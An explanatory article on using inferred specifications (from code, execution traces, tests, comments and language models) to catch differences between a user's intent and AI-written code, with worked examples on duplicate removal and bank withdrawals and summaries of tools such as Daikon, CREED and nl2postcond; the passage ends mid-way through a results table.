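# Using inferred specifications to catch gaps between intended and actual behaviour in AI-written code

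## What is an inferred specification, and which gap is it meant to catch?

A specification is a machine-checkable description of what a program should do. Most software has none, because writing one by hand is slow and difficult. An inferred specification is one produced by a tool rather than a person. Older tools derive it from a program's code or recorded runs, while newer ones use a large language model to translate a comment or a request into a specification. If AI-written code conflicts with such a specification, the program may not do what its user wanted.

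A request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers shows how this can happen. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one programmer returns [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each value. Another returns [1, 3, 4], because the 2 occurred twice and so both copies go. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, an essay from Microsoft Research, gives this function as a typical model's response:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
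    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The function makes the numbers keys in a dictionary, which keeps only one copy of each, and then reads the keys back in order. It returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. For someone who wanted [1, 3, 4], the program is wrong even though it runs and looks right.

A postcondition, which is a condition that must hold after a function returns, can tell the two readings apart:

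```python
# Keep one copy of each value
assert set(result) == set(numbers)
assert len(result) == len(set(result))

# Drop every value that occurs more than once
assert set(result) == {x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1}
assert len(result) == len(set(result))
```

Here `set` collects the distinct values in a list, and the line with `len` checks that no value appears twice in the result. The output [1, 2, 3, 4] satisfies the first pair of assertions but fails the second pair, because it contains 2, which occurs twice in the input.

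The example comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python programming tasks. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) showed that GPT-4 could turn the same ambiguous comment into a postcondition for either reading. The programmer in the example wanted all copies of any repeated value removed.

### Two gaps between a wish and a program

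The intent is what the person wants the code to do, whether or not they said so. The stated requirement is the part of the intent that they wrote down, in a prompt, a ticket or a comment. The actual behaviour is what the code does when it runs. A divergence is any difference between the behaviour and the intent. It can arise between the intent and the stated requirement, or between the stated requirement and the behaviour.

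One gap is between what the user intends and what they write. A user who wants [1, 3, 4] but types only "remove duplicates" hasn't said that repeated numbers should be dropped entirely, so the function above is a reasonable implementation of the request. The other gap is between what the user writes and what the code does. If the user had typed "drop every number that occurs more than once", the same function would contradict the request.

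Checking code against the stated requirement can catch only the gap between the statement and the code. Software engineers call this verification, as distinct from validation, which checks whether the requirement itself was right. Inference can still help a little with the gap between what the user intended and what they stated. If two specifications both fit the user's sentence but require different outputs for the same list, the sentence is ambiguous, and a tool can let the user choose between them, as Lahiri and colleagues' TiCoder system does with small tests.

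Without that question the tool has to guess, and a wrong guess can pass every later check. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examined specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. Other researchers had asked GPT-4 for both a specification and the code, and had kept only the pairs in which the verifier could prove that the code met the specification. In one pair, the task was to remove all elements that have duplicates, but GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each. The code still passed verification because it was based on the same misreading.

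### What a specification contains and how a machine checks it

Besides postconditions, specifications contain preconditions, which must hold before a function runs, and invariants, which must hold throughout. If a program keeps a list of registered users and must never register anyone twice, "no name occurs twice" is an invariant of that list.

Preconditions are easy to overlook, and omitting one can cause a false alarm, in which a check fails although the code is right. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) discusses a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number *n*, assuming that *n* is greater than 1 and not itself prime. A postcondition from Endres and colleagues' experiments required the result to be a prime that divides *n*, but it had no accompanying precondition. CrossHair, a verifier for Python, then tried *n* = 1 and reported a bug in correct code.

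Every check also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is right. In an ordinary test, the oracle is the expected answer a programmer typed in. A postcondition is more general because it can be used to check outputs for inputs nobody thought of beforehand.

Given a specification, there are three main ways to check code against it, and they differ in what a pass guarantees.

Tests run the code only on chosen inputs, so passing them doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on other inputs. For example, a test of `remove_duplicates` on [1, 2, 3] passes under both readings because the list has no repeats.

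Run-time assertions stay in the program and check every execution. They cover inputs that no tester foresaw, but they detect a fault only when an input triggers it, which may be months after release. They also slow the program down. The `numbers.count` assertion above rescans the whole list for each element, so a list ten times as long takes about a hundred times as long to check.

Proof uses a program verifier, which treats the code and the specification as mathematics and tries to show that no permitted input breaks the postcondition. For the function above and the "drop every value" postcondition, the attempt must fail, and the verifier might return [0, 0] as a counterexample. Proof gives the strongest guarantee of the three, but it needs a richer specification and more tooling, and verifiers sometimes cannot decide either way. As the Dafny case shows, proof guarantees only that the code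 agrees with the specification.

### Sound and complete specifications

The value of these checks therefore depends on the specification, which can be unsound or incomplete. A specification is sound if every correct implementation satisfies it, and complete if every incorrect implementation violates it.

The postcondition `true` holds for every program, so it is perfectly sound, meaning it never raises a false alarm, but it catches no faulty code. The postcondition `false` rejects every program, whether faulty or correct. Useful specifications lie between these extremes. Researchers usually estimate completeness, the ability to catch faulty code, by the share of mutants (deliberately faulty versions of a program) that a specification rejects.

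Endres and colleagues print two GPT-4 postconditions for the duplicates task. Each is sound for its own reading of the task but weak, meaning that it accepts faulty code because it checks too little. The one for "keep one copy" only compares the number of distinct values before and after, so a function that returns the list unchanged would pass. The one for "drop every value" only requires each number in the result to have occurred once in the input, so an empty result would pass. The fuller versions given earlier rule out both errors, but they still don't check order and would accept [4, 3, 1].

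That last omission makes the specification incomplete only if the user needs the original order. If the user doesn't care about order, adding a line about it would make the specification unsound, because it would reject a correct program that happens to return [4, 3, 1]. Soundness and completeness therefore depend on the user's intent, which no tool can read directly.

The terms vary between papers. Endres and colleagues call a sound specification "correct", and *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for specifications of Rust programs, uses "soundness" for the ability to reject wrong outputs, which is what "completeness" means here.

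### Why coding agents make the problem larger

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human review. Earlier assistants suggested a line or a short block, which the developer accepted or refused. Lahiri argues that the shift to agents widens the gap between what users mean and what programs do, because agents produce code faster than people can examine it, and because their code looks plausible, which makes its errors harder to see than those in hand-written code.

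Developers report both problems. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-generated code, and 52% said they carefully review most or all of it. About half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The most common reason for interrupting an agent, chosen by 65%, was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction.

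The share of agent-written code that goes entirely unreviewed is harder to measure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests (proposals to change a shared codebase) on the hosting site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61%. Of the reviewed ones, 59% had comments only from AI tools, so roughly 16% of the whole set had a recorded review involving a person. Developers can also read a change without leaving a comment, which these figures would miss. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' pull requests went unreviewed slightly less often, at 29% compared with 35%.

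Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human level of about 14% by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent; the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' code receives more or less independent review than people's code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

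The developer who made the request is well placed to catch divergences because they know the intent better than any colleague, but they may not read closely. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports an industry survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, yet 58% said that they understand the intent of the changes but not every detail. The two versions of `remove_duplicates` differ in just such a detail, so a reviewer who checks only that the function removes duplicates will approve either.

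*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, faster and at larger scale than people can. It keeps a role for people in a few kinds of high-stakes change, including those whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Such requirements fall in the gap between what people intend and what they state, and the duplicates example suggests that this gap also occurs in lower-stakes work.

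### Missing specifications as the bottleneck

Lahiri argues that test runners, verifiers and proof assistants have matured over decades but can't be used without a specification to check against, so specifications are scarcer than the means to verify them. Lahiri therefore proposes "intent formalization", the automatic translation of informal requests into checkable statements. These would range from a few tests where a request is most ambiguous to full specifications for proof.

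Richter and Wehrheim also name the lack of specifications as the main obstacle to using verifiers in practice. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), coding agents wrote security software together with its proofs, and the verifier confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. Some defects still survived because the statements proved were inadequate. One was an encoder for post-quantum cryptography that worked for only one parameter set. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tested systems that write both specification and code for 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, and found that the quality of the specification still limited how often the whole process succeeded.

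Lahiri's stronger claim, that formal specifications are the only scalable way to check code once people stop reviewing it, goes further than the evidence, which the essay describes as coming mainly from benchmark problems. Verifiers also have limits, such as trouble with recursive definitions, which the essay lists as an open problem. The larger difficulty is that an inferred specification can be wrong, and Lahiri accepts that only the user can judge whether it is correct.

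### Where a specification can come from

How far an inferred specification can be trusted depends first on what the tool inferred it from. Applied to the duplicates function, the main sources would yield conditions like these:

| Source | What a tool might infer |
|---|---|
| The code | Every value in the input also appears in the result |
| Execution records | In all recorded runs, the result was no longer than the input |
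| Tests | A test that expects [1, 3, 4] from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] suggests that repeated values disappear |
| Text, such as a request, comment or manual | "Remove duplicates" supports either reading |
| General knowledge | A function that removes items should not add new ones |

Inferred specifications traditionally come from execution records. Daikon, a tool from 1999, monitors a program as it runs and reports conditions that held every time. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) notes that the results of such methods depend heavily on how varied the available tests are. Other tools search large codebases for patterns, such as two functions that programmers nearly always call together. Language models can also draw on general knowledge from the many programs and manuals in their training data, so they can propose conditions that no comment mentions. Newer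 methods also control which sources a model is given. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) gives the model test code and observations from runs, but not the implementation.

The table's first row shows why it is withheld. "Every value in the input also appears in the result" accurately describes the function above, but for a user who wanted [1, 3, 4], it describes the fault. A misled specification is one that accepts faulty code because it presents the fault as intended, and any tool that learns only from the suspect code risks producing one.

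## Can a specification inferred from the code alone show that the code is wrong?

Code always satisfies an accurate description of its own behaviour, even if that behaviour is not what the user wanted. A specification can reveal the mismatch only if it contains information that didn't come from the behaviour being checked.

The same argument works in terms of sets. *B* is the set of input-output pairs that the code produces, and *S* is the set that the specification allows. The code passes if every pair in *B* is also in *S*, so an alarm requires *S* to leave out at least one pair in *B*. But a tool that learns only from *B* has no basis for choosing which pair to leave out.

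*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) formalises this problem as finding an algorithm that takes unlabelled records of programs using an interface, both correctly and incorrectly, and returns exactly the correct patterns of use. No such algorithm exists, because any collection of records is compatible with any set of correct patterns.

Proving that a program satisfies its inferred specification doesn't show that the program does what was intended. Nimmer and Ernst (2002) inferred specifications from program runs, then used a static checker, a tool that analyses code without running it, to verify that the programs satisfied them. Small test suites captured nearly all the behaviour that the checker needed. Inferred rules can therefore hold well beyond the runs they came from, but a program with a consistent fault could pass the same check.

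The argument is incomplete because it covers only behaviour, and source code also contains names, comments and error messages that hint at its purpose. For example, the name `withdraw_if_covered` suggests a rule about overdrafts even if the function enforces none.

### How Daikon infers rules from recorded runs

Daikon, the best-known tool for inference from execution records, shows the obstacle at work. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, describe its method, which has four steps:

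1. Daikon adds code to the program that writes out the value of every variable in scope whenever a function starts or returns. Someone then runs the program on a set of tests.
2. Daikon takes a fixed list of formula types and fills them in with the program's variables. Some involve one variable (*x* is constant, *x* is never 0, *x* lies between *a* and *b*), some two (*x* ≤ *y*, *y* = *ax* + *b*) and some three (*z* = *ax* + *by* + *c*). Others concern lists, for example whether a list is sorted. Daikon also tries the formulas on derived quantities, such as a list's length or sum.
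3. It tests each formula against the recorded values one by one and drops the formula at the first value that contradicts it.
4. It estimates how likely each surviving formula would be to hold by chance, and reports only those for which that probability is small.

The last step matters because many formulas hold by coincidence over a few runs. Suppose a variable took values across a range of 100 whole numbers that includes 0, but was never 0. If every value in the range were equally likely, the chance of missing 0 in *s* runs would be (1 − 1/100)^*s*. After 100 runs that is about 37%, so "never 0" could easily be a coincidence. After 500 runs it is about 0.7%, which is below the paper's 1% limit, so Daikon reports the rule. The calculation doesn't measure how likely the rule is to hold on untried inputs.

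Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a textbook program that adds up the numbers in an array, using 100 random arrays. It recovered the textbook's specification, that the result equals the sum of the elements, and found a necessary condition the textbook had left out, that *N* equals the array's length. But it also reported that *N* lies between 7 and 13, which was true only because the test arrays had those lengths.

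### A withdrawal function that allows overdrafts

Suppose a bank wants a function that refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance and leaves the balance unchanged. An AI system writes this instead:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    return balance - amount
```

The testers try only ordinary withdrawals: 30 from 100, 20 from 80, 50 from 50, and enough others like them to satisfy the chance filter. Then they add one overdraft, 60 from 40, and the function returns −20. Three of Daikon's candidate formulas fare as follows:

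| Candidate | Ordinary withdrawals only | With the overdraft added |
|---|---|---|
| `result == balance - amount` | kept | kept |
| `amount <= balance` | kept | discarded |
| `result >= 0` | kept | discarded |

Daikon infers rules from the ordinary withdrawals, and these rules look like what the bank wants. Every recorded run satisfies them, so none raises an alarm. A reader might even conclude that the function never returns a negative balance.

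Adding the overdraft run doesn't help. It exposes the fault by breaking two rules, but Daikon then discards those rules. The remaining rule is a misled specification because it describes the missing check as normal behaviour. With or without the overdraft run, Daikon cannot raise an alarm on the traces it learned from, because it keeps only formulas that all those traces satisfy.

The rules from the first set of runs could still catch the fault later. If the developers leave `result >= 0` in the program as an assertion, it will fail the first time a customer overdraws. In that case, the outside information comes from the testers, who happened to choose only withdrawals the bank would allow. But if their test balances were spread evenly from 0 to 100, Daikon could also infer `balance <= 100`. That assertion would fail for the first customer with 200 in the account, and the traces don't show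 which of the two rules the bank cares about.

### Comparing a program with its earlier version

An older version of the program can supply the missing information. Suppose the old `withdraw` refused overdrafts and a coding agent then rewrote it as above. In the old version, the attempt to withdraw 60 from a balance of 40 returned 40, so Daikon would keep `result >= 0` and discard `result == balance - amount`. When the developers run the new version on the same tests, it returns −20, which violates `result >= 0`.

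Ernst and colleagues tried a comparison of this kind on a 563-line C program that replaces text matching a pattern. The program had no comments or documentation. Two programmers added a "+" operator, for one or more repetitions, to its pattern language. They did this by copying and changing the function that handled "\*", for zero or more. They compared the rules inferred before and after the edit. Most were unchanged, which suggested that the edit had not disturbed the rest of the program. One rule differed between the old function and its modified version. The old function moved a position in the stored pattern forward by one, and the modified version moved it by at least two. The programmers expected that difference because the new operator stores a second copy of the pattern it applies to, which takes up two or more characters.

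A comparison of versions reports every change in behaviour, including the ones the user asked for, so someone still has to decide which changes were intended. It also treats the old version's faults as correct, and it can't be used on a newly written function, which has no old version.

Code can also be checked against rules inferred from other programs for the same task. Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on 424 student programs that divided pizzas among a group, and chose eight relevant rules from the programs with perfect grades. One was that fewer slices should be left over than there were people eating. Programs with low grades tended to satisfy fewer of the eight. This method relied on the graders for outside information about which programs were correct, and the rules were only a rough guide to correctness. No perfect program satisfied more than six of them, partly because some students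 calculated a value while printing it and never stored it in a variable that Daikon could record.

### Contradictions and majorities

If most of a large codebase is right, it can serve as a standard for finding errors in the rest. Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), used this idea to search Linux and OpenBSD for errors without knowing the rules the systems were supposed to follow. They noted that Daikon had found very few errors, in part because it observes only the paths that tests execute. Their own checkers instead analyse the source code to infer what its programmers must or may have believed.

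Some of a programmer's beliefs can be inferred directly from a line of code. In one Linux driver, a programmer tested whether a pointer called `card` was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. Inside the branch for the null case, the code read data through the same pointer to print an error message. The read implies that `card` isn't null, which contradicts the test, so one of the two must be wrong. A checker can find this contradiction without comparing the code to a second program. Checkers for this and two similar kinds of contradiction found 205 errors in one version of Linux, with 40 false alarms.

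These results are consistent with the rule that code alone can't show that it is wrong, because the checkers also rely on general knowledge from outside the program: reading through a null pointer is an error, and programmers don't normally write pointless tests. That knowledge is enough to catch crashes, but it can't show whether `return balance - amount` is wrong, because that line contradicts nothing.

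Other beliefs are only probable. If a call to `lock` is followed by a call to `unlock`, the programmer may have meant them as a pair, or the order may be a coincidence. The checkers provisionally treat every such pattern as a rule, count how often the code keeps it, and rank the exceptions by the statistic

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where *n* is the number of places where the rule could apply, *e* is the number where the code keeps it, and p₀ is the share expected in advance, which Engler and colleagues usually set at 0.9. The top of the fraction measures how far the observed share lies above 90%. The bottom is the standard error, which shrinks as the number of cases grows.

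| Rule kept | Share | z |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | 90% | 0 |
| 19 times in 20 | 95% | 0.75 |
| 95 times in 100 | 95% | 1.67 |
| 99 times in 100 | 99% | 3 |
| 999 times in 1,000 | 99.9% | 10.4 |

A rule kept 9 times in 10 and a rule kept 99 times in 100 each have one exception. The first rule scores 0 because its share is exactly the expected one. The second scores 3 because its share is 0.09 above expectation and the standard error is 0.03. An inspector would therefore look at the second rule's exception much earlier. The two middle rows both have a share of 95%, but the one based on 100 cases scores higher because its sample is larger.

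At first, Engler and colleagues accepted every rule that scored above a cut-off, but a low cut-off produced too many false alarms and a high one left nothing interesting. Ranking the individual errors worked better, because an inspector can start at the top and stop when too many reports turn out to be wrong.

One of the checkers looked for functions whose results programmers nearly always test for failure, and reported the calls where they had not. It found 195 errors in the two systems, with 37 false alarms. Of these errors, 116 involved functions that Engler and colleagues had not known could fail, so a hand-written list of rules would have missed them.

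In the bank example, the method would need other code that handles withdrawals. If 99 of 100 functions that reduce a balance first call `check_funds`, the one that doesn't will rank high as a suspected bug. But the exception may be deliberate, as for an account with an agreed overdraft. The majority may also be inflated by copied code. Engler and colleagues found one null-pointer mistake that programmers had copied into twenty places, and a count would treat those copies as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

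Ammons and colleagues got around the impossibility result described above by assuming that common behaviour is usually correct. They applied this assumption to the order in which programs call an interface. A server, for instance, should create a network socket, prepare it, accept connections and then close it. Their tool records these calls in running programs and builds a state machine, a diagram of which call may follow which, with each step weighted by its frequency. It then removes the rare steps.

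Their example server usually follows the correct order, but one early `return` leaves the socket open. If that line seldom runs, most traces will be correct and the mined rule will require the socket to be closed. A verifier can then search every path through the program and find the faulty one, even if no test has reached it. However, removing rare steps can also remove unusual but legitimate uses.

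Comparing code with a single majority pattern makes less sense when there are several right ways to do something. Murali, Chaudhuri and Jermaine (2017), in *Finding Likely Errors with Bayesian Specifications*, trained a statistical model on a large collection of Android apps. The model uses the interface calls in a new program to estimate which patterns of use are relevant, then predicts how such a program should behave. The anomaly score measures how far apart this prediction and the program's possible sequences of calls are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.

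One app in the study builds a dialog box and adds a list of items to it only if one of two conditions holds. If neither does, the app displays a box with a title, no content and no button to close it. The Android API permits that sequence of calls, so an ordinary checker would not report an error. The statistical model gives the sequence a low probability because other apps with similar dialogs nearly always put something in them. Here too, the information about what users want comes from other people's programs.

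### People reading the inferred rules

A person who knows the intent can also compare it directly with the inferred rules. In this way, the two programmers who extended the C program found a fault that a suite of 5,542 tests had apparently not revealed. They expected one position in the stored pattern always to be smaller than another, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. They searched the traces for cases where the two were equal and found that some patterns had overflowed an array of 100 elements. The inferred rule was accurate, and they found the fault only because the rule conflicted with what they expected.

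It is not clear how often readers recognise that an inferred rule is wrong. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues gave 30 students in South Korea one of three small Java classes, annotated with 84 to 127 rules from Daikon, and asked them to mark each rule as correct or incorrect. On average, the students misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct rules and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the group. The 58.6% figure came from the smallest class, a simple stack with 35 statements.

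Staats and colleagues had expected people to accept some wrong rules, but not to reject so many right ones. Accepting a wrong rule will cause false alarms, and rejecting a right one means it can no longer catch a fault. The researchers found no strong correlation between these errors and the students' grades or experience, or the complexity of the programs or rules.

The task was hard in that the students worked from paper printouts of unfamiliar code, and the undergraduates had only 35 minutes, or about 25 seconds per rule. But it was easier in one way than overseeing AI-written code would be, because Staats and colleagues told the students to assume that the program was right and to judge only whether each rule matched what the code did. They also left out preconditions, reasoning that a tester cannot know what a function's author intended. Someone checking an AI system's work would have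 to compare each rule with the intent as well.

That second comparison can be difficult even when every rule is true. For the version of `withdraw` whose traces contain an overdraft, Daikon's output includes `result == balance - amount`, which looks like a sensible description of a withdrawal. To find the fault, the reader has to notice that `result >= 0` is missing.

### What tests add

Tests are a more promising source, because a programmer who writes an expected answer is stating a requirement. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* examined how well a language model can write specifications from test code and recorded runs, without seeing the implementation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote specifications for 22 small Java tasks, such as finding the largest of several numbers or sorting an array. A bounded model checker then searched for violations of each candidate specification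 among all executions with up to five loop repetitions. A second check tested whether the specification allowed everything seen in the recorded runs. If a candidate failed, the model received the result and tried again, for at most three iterations.

Eleven of the 22 tasks ended with a specification that passed both checks, seven of them at the first attempt. In nine others, the model used features of the specification language that the checker didn't support, so those results are little evidence of whether the specifications were right. The last two failed because the checker reported a violation without a useful counterexample, and the model could only guess at a repair.

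In the paper's worked example, a deposit function adds an amount to a balance and updates an internal checksum. The test checks only the balance, but the recorded runs show both values. The model inferred from the test and the runs that the balance rises by the amount and the checksum by 31 times the amount. If someone later deletes the line that updates the checksum, the original test will still pass but the specification will catch the change. The balance rule came from an expected answer in the test, whereas the checksum rule came only from observing the code, so the model would have inferred the same rule even if the factor of 31 had been a mistake.

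None of this measured whether the method finds faults in the code it learns from. The paper studies long-lived industrial software and assumes that the existing implementation is correct, so a specification succeeds if it agrees with that implementation. Applied to the faulty `withdraw`, the procedure could work against the user. A model might well propose `result >= 0`, a natural rule for a bank balance. The checker would find that withdrawing 60 from an account holding 40 breaks this rule, report an error in the specification, and prompt a revision that permits the withdrawal.

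The tests in the experiment also came from a language model, gpt-oss-120b, and covered 76.9% of the implementations' instructions on average. Such tests are based on a model's interpretation of what a function with that name should do. For sorting an array, that interpretation is probably close to anyone's, but the tests cannot check for a preference that the user has never mentioned.

By contrast, a test written by the bank records a real requirement, such as that trying to withdraw 60 from a balance of 40 must leave 40. This test would catch the fault without any inference, but a model could generalise from a few such examples to a rule for every withdrawal larger than the balance. That rule would then apply to amounts and functions that the tests don't cover. For this to work, the procedure must treat a conflict between the rule and the code as a possible fault in the code.

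### Assumptions that a language model reads out of code

CREED, a recent tool presented in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026), does treat such conflicts as possible faults. It applies Engler's idea of programmers' beliefs to security flaws, but uses a language model instead of fixed templates. The model receives a single function and a prompt that leads it through several steps. It first identifies what the code does, line by line and as a whole, and then infers what the developer must have assumed in writing it that way. Next, it assesses whether each assumption is reasonable by the standards of security practice and identifies the conditions under which it would fail. Finally, it reports the potential vulnerabilities that follow.

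The main example is a login function from an application called PolarLearn. In outline, and translated into Python, it works like this:

```python
def sign_in(email, password):
    user = find_user(email)
    if user is None:
        return "invalid credentials"
    hashed = hash_password(password, user.salt)
    if hashed != user.password:
        return "invalid credentials"
    create_session(user.id)
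    return True
```

The login function returns the same message whether the email address is unknown or the password is wrong. CREED infers from this that the developer wanted the two cases to be indistinguishable, so that an attacker could not find out who has an account. It judges the assumption reasonable, because a generic message is the standard defence, and then looks for conditions under which the assumption fails. The function hashes the password only if the account exists, and hashing takes time. An attacker can therefore try a list of addresses and identify the ones with accounts by their slower responses.

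The two identical messages in the code were part of the evidence about the developer's intent. A tool that recorded only return values would infer that both cases give the same answer and find nothing wrong. CREED could find the fault only with knowledge of why developers use identical messages and of how response times can leak the same secret. That knowledge came from the language model's training.

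Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 vulnerable functions from 45 projects in ten programming languages. All of the vulnerabilities became public after the training cutoff of the model they used, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A report counted as a hit only if it explained the known vulnerability's cause and the conditions for exploiting it. A second model, GPT-5.4, made the first judgement, and people verified every match. The main comparisons, all with the same underlying model, were these:

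| Method | Vulnerabilities explained (of 50) | Reports per hit | Flaw reported only in the unpatched version | Flaw still reported after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | 39 | 7.9 | 33 | 6 |
| Plain security prompt with extended thinking | 34 | 11.3 | 26 | 8 |
| Plain prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 27 | 5.2 | 27 | 0 |
| Several agents that debate the findings | 21 | 3.3 | 20 | 1 |

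CREED explained the most vulnerabilities, and it needed about 30% fewer reports per hit than the strongest alternative. The two methods with shorter lists of reports missed many more vulnerabilities. Only CREED found the timing leak in the login function. It also explained 15 of the 21 vulnerabilities that Liu and Böhme judged impossible to express as a general pattern for a conventional code analyser.

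Running CREED on the patched versions tests whether it detects the flaw itself or only flags code that looks suspicious. For 33 of the 50 pairs, CREED reported the flaw in the vulnerable function and not in the repaired one. In six pairs it reported the same flaw in both, so about one in seven of its hits remained after the developers had fixed the problem. The simpler step-by-step prompt never reported the same flaw in both versions, but it found 12 fewer vulnerabilities.

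The figure of 7.9 reports per hit overstates how noisy CREED is, because it counts every report about anything other than the known vulnerability as wasted effort. Liu and Böhme examined the first report for each function by hand. Of these 50 reports, 23 described the known vulnerability, 14 described other real vulnerabilities and 13 were false alarms. In ten of the false alarms, CREED correctly identified how the function could fail, but code elsewhere in the program prevented that failure. Every function in the test was known to be vulnerable, so the share of false alarms may well be higher in ordinary code.

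General knowledge can't always stand in for the intent. One vulnerability that CREED missed was in a function that decides who may share a file. The function checked only for permission to share, but in that application a user must also be allowed to download a file in order to share it. Neither the function nor standard security practice contains that rule, and Liu and Böhme conclude that a tool would need the application's own policy to apply it. The overdraft example is similar, since some accounts allow overdrafts and only the bank knows which.

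## How does a language model turn a request into a specification that catches bugs?

Rules like the bank's overdraft policy are often written down in the comment above a function, its documentation or the request that led to it. Before language models, tools could turn such text into checks only if it followed familiar patterns. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) matched comments from Linux and three other large programs to 12 templates about locks and function calls, such as "the caller must hold this lock". It found 60 conflicts between comments and code, which the researchers judged to be 33 bugs and 27 bad comments, with a false-alarm rate of 38.8%. *@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) dealt only with null parameters. It looked for a word like "not" within three words of "null", so it took "must not be null" to mean that the function should raise an error when given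 null. *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications* (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018) introduced Jdoctor, a tool that could express more kinds of conditions because it matched nouns in a comment to variables in the code and verbs to operations. Jdoctor turned "must be positive and less than 1.0" into `fpp > 0 && fpp < 1.0`. About 92% of its translations were right, and it recovered 83% of the conditions in the comments.

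### From a comment to a postcondition

A language model doesn't need templates to write a specification. Endres and colleagues' method, nl2postcond, gives the model a function's name, parameters and comment, and prompts it to write a postcondition as an assertion. The prompt also requires the condition to be general and free of side effects. Without that wording, the models tended to return tests of single inputs or code that changed the program's state.

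Endres and colleagues varied whether they included a correct implementation of the function in the prompt, and whether they asked the model to specify the function's whole behaviour (the "base" prompt) or one aspect of it (the "simple" prompt).

One HumanEval task is to replace every space in a text with an underscore, except that any run of more than two spaces becomes a hyphen. With the base prompt, GPT-4 wrote a single assertion to cover the whole task, but one clause wrongly banned two underscores in a row, which is the correct output for two consecutive spaces. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring only that the result contain no spaces. This postcondition is sound, but it would accept a function that never inserted a hyphen.

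An assertion with several clauses is sound only if every clause is sound. If a model gets each clause right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, an assertion with four clauses will be sound only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. But each extra clause can catch faults that the others miss, so asking the model for fewer clauses makes the specification more likely to be sound but also weaker.

### Measuring soundness and completeness

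To measure both properties, Endres and colleagues use a correct reference program *r*, a set of test inputs *T* and a set of mutants *M*. A postcondition passes their soundness test, which they call test-set correctness, if it holds for the reference program's output on every test input:

post(i, r(i)) is true for every i in T

For a postcondition that passes, the bug-completeness score is the share of mutants that violate it on at least one test input:

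score = (number of mutants c in M for which post(i, c(i)) is false for some i in T) / (number of mutants in M)

A correct version of the bank's `withdraw` subtracts the amount if the balance covers it and otherwise returns the balance unchanged. The table shows its outputs and those of four mutants for three test inputs, each a balance and an amount.

| Version | (100, 30) | (50, 50) | (40, 60) |
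|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| A: never checks the balance | 70 | 0 | −20 |
| B: refuses to pay out the whole balance | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| C: never pays out | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| D: subtracts the wrong way round, without a check | −70 | 0 | 20 |

Four candidate specifications then score as follows:

| Postcondition | Sound on the tests? | Mutants rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
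| `result >= 0` | yes | A, D | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| `amount > balance or result == balance - amount` | yes | B, C, D | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Both of the above | yes | A, B, C, D | 4/4 = 1 |
| `result < balance` | no, because 40 < 40 is false | – | – |

Both measures depend on how good the tests and mutants are. Without the overdraft test, `result < balance` would count as sound. Even the pair of conditions with the perfect score would accept a program that sets the balance to 0 whenever a customer asks for too much, because the result isn't negative and the second condition doesn't apply to overdrafts.

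Endres and colleagues checked postconditions with EvalPlus, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but about 775 tests for each. They examined 900 postconditions by hand and found that these tests had wrongly passed only 1.1% of them. To create mutants (buggy solutions), they had GPT-3.5 attempt each problem 200 times and kept the distinct failures, then asked it for 200 more solutions with a deliberate error. The median problem had 55 mutants. The natural mistakes were harder to catch than the deliberate ones.

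### What GPT-4 achieved in 2023

For each problem and each prompt, the models wrote ten postconditions. GPT-4 did best of the three models tested, and its results from the comment alone were these:

| Prompt | Single postconditions that were sound | Problems with at least one sound postcondition in ten | Natural mistakes rejected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (whole behaviour) | 63% | 144 of 164 (88%) | 81% |
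| Simple (one aspect) | 77% | 158 of 164 (96%) | 40% |

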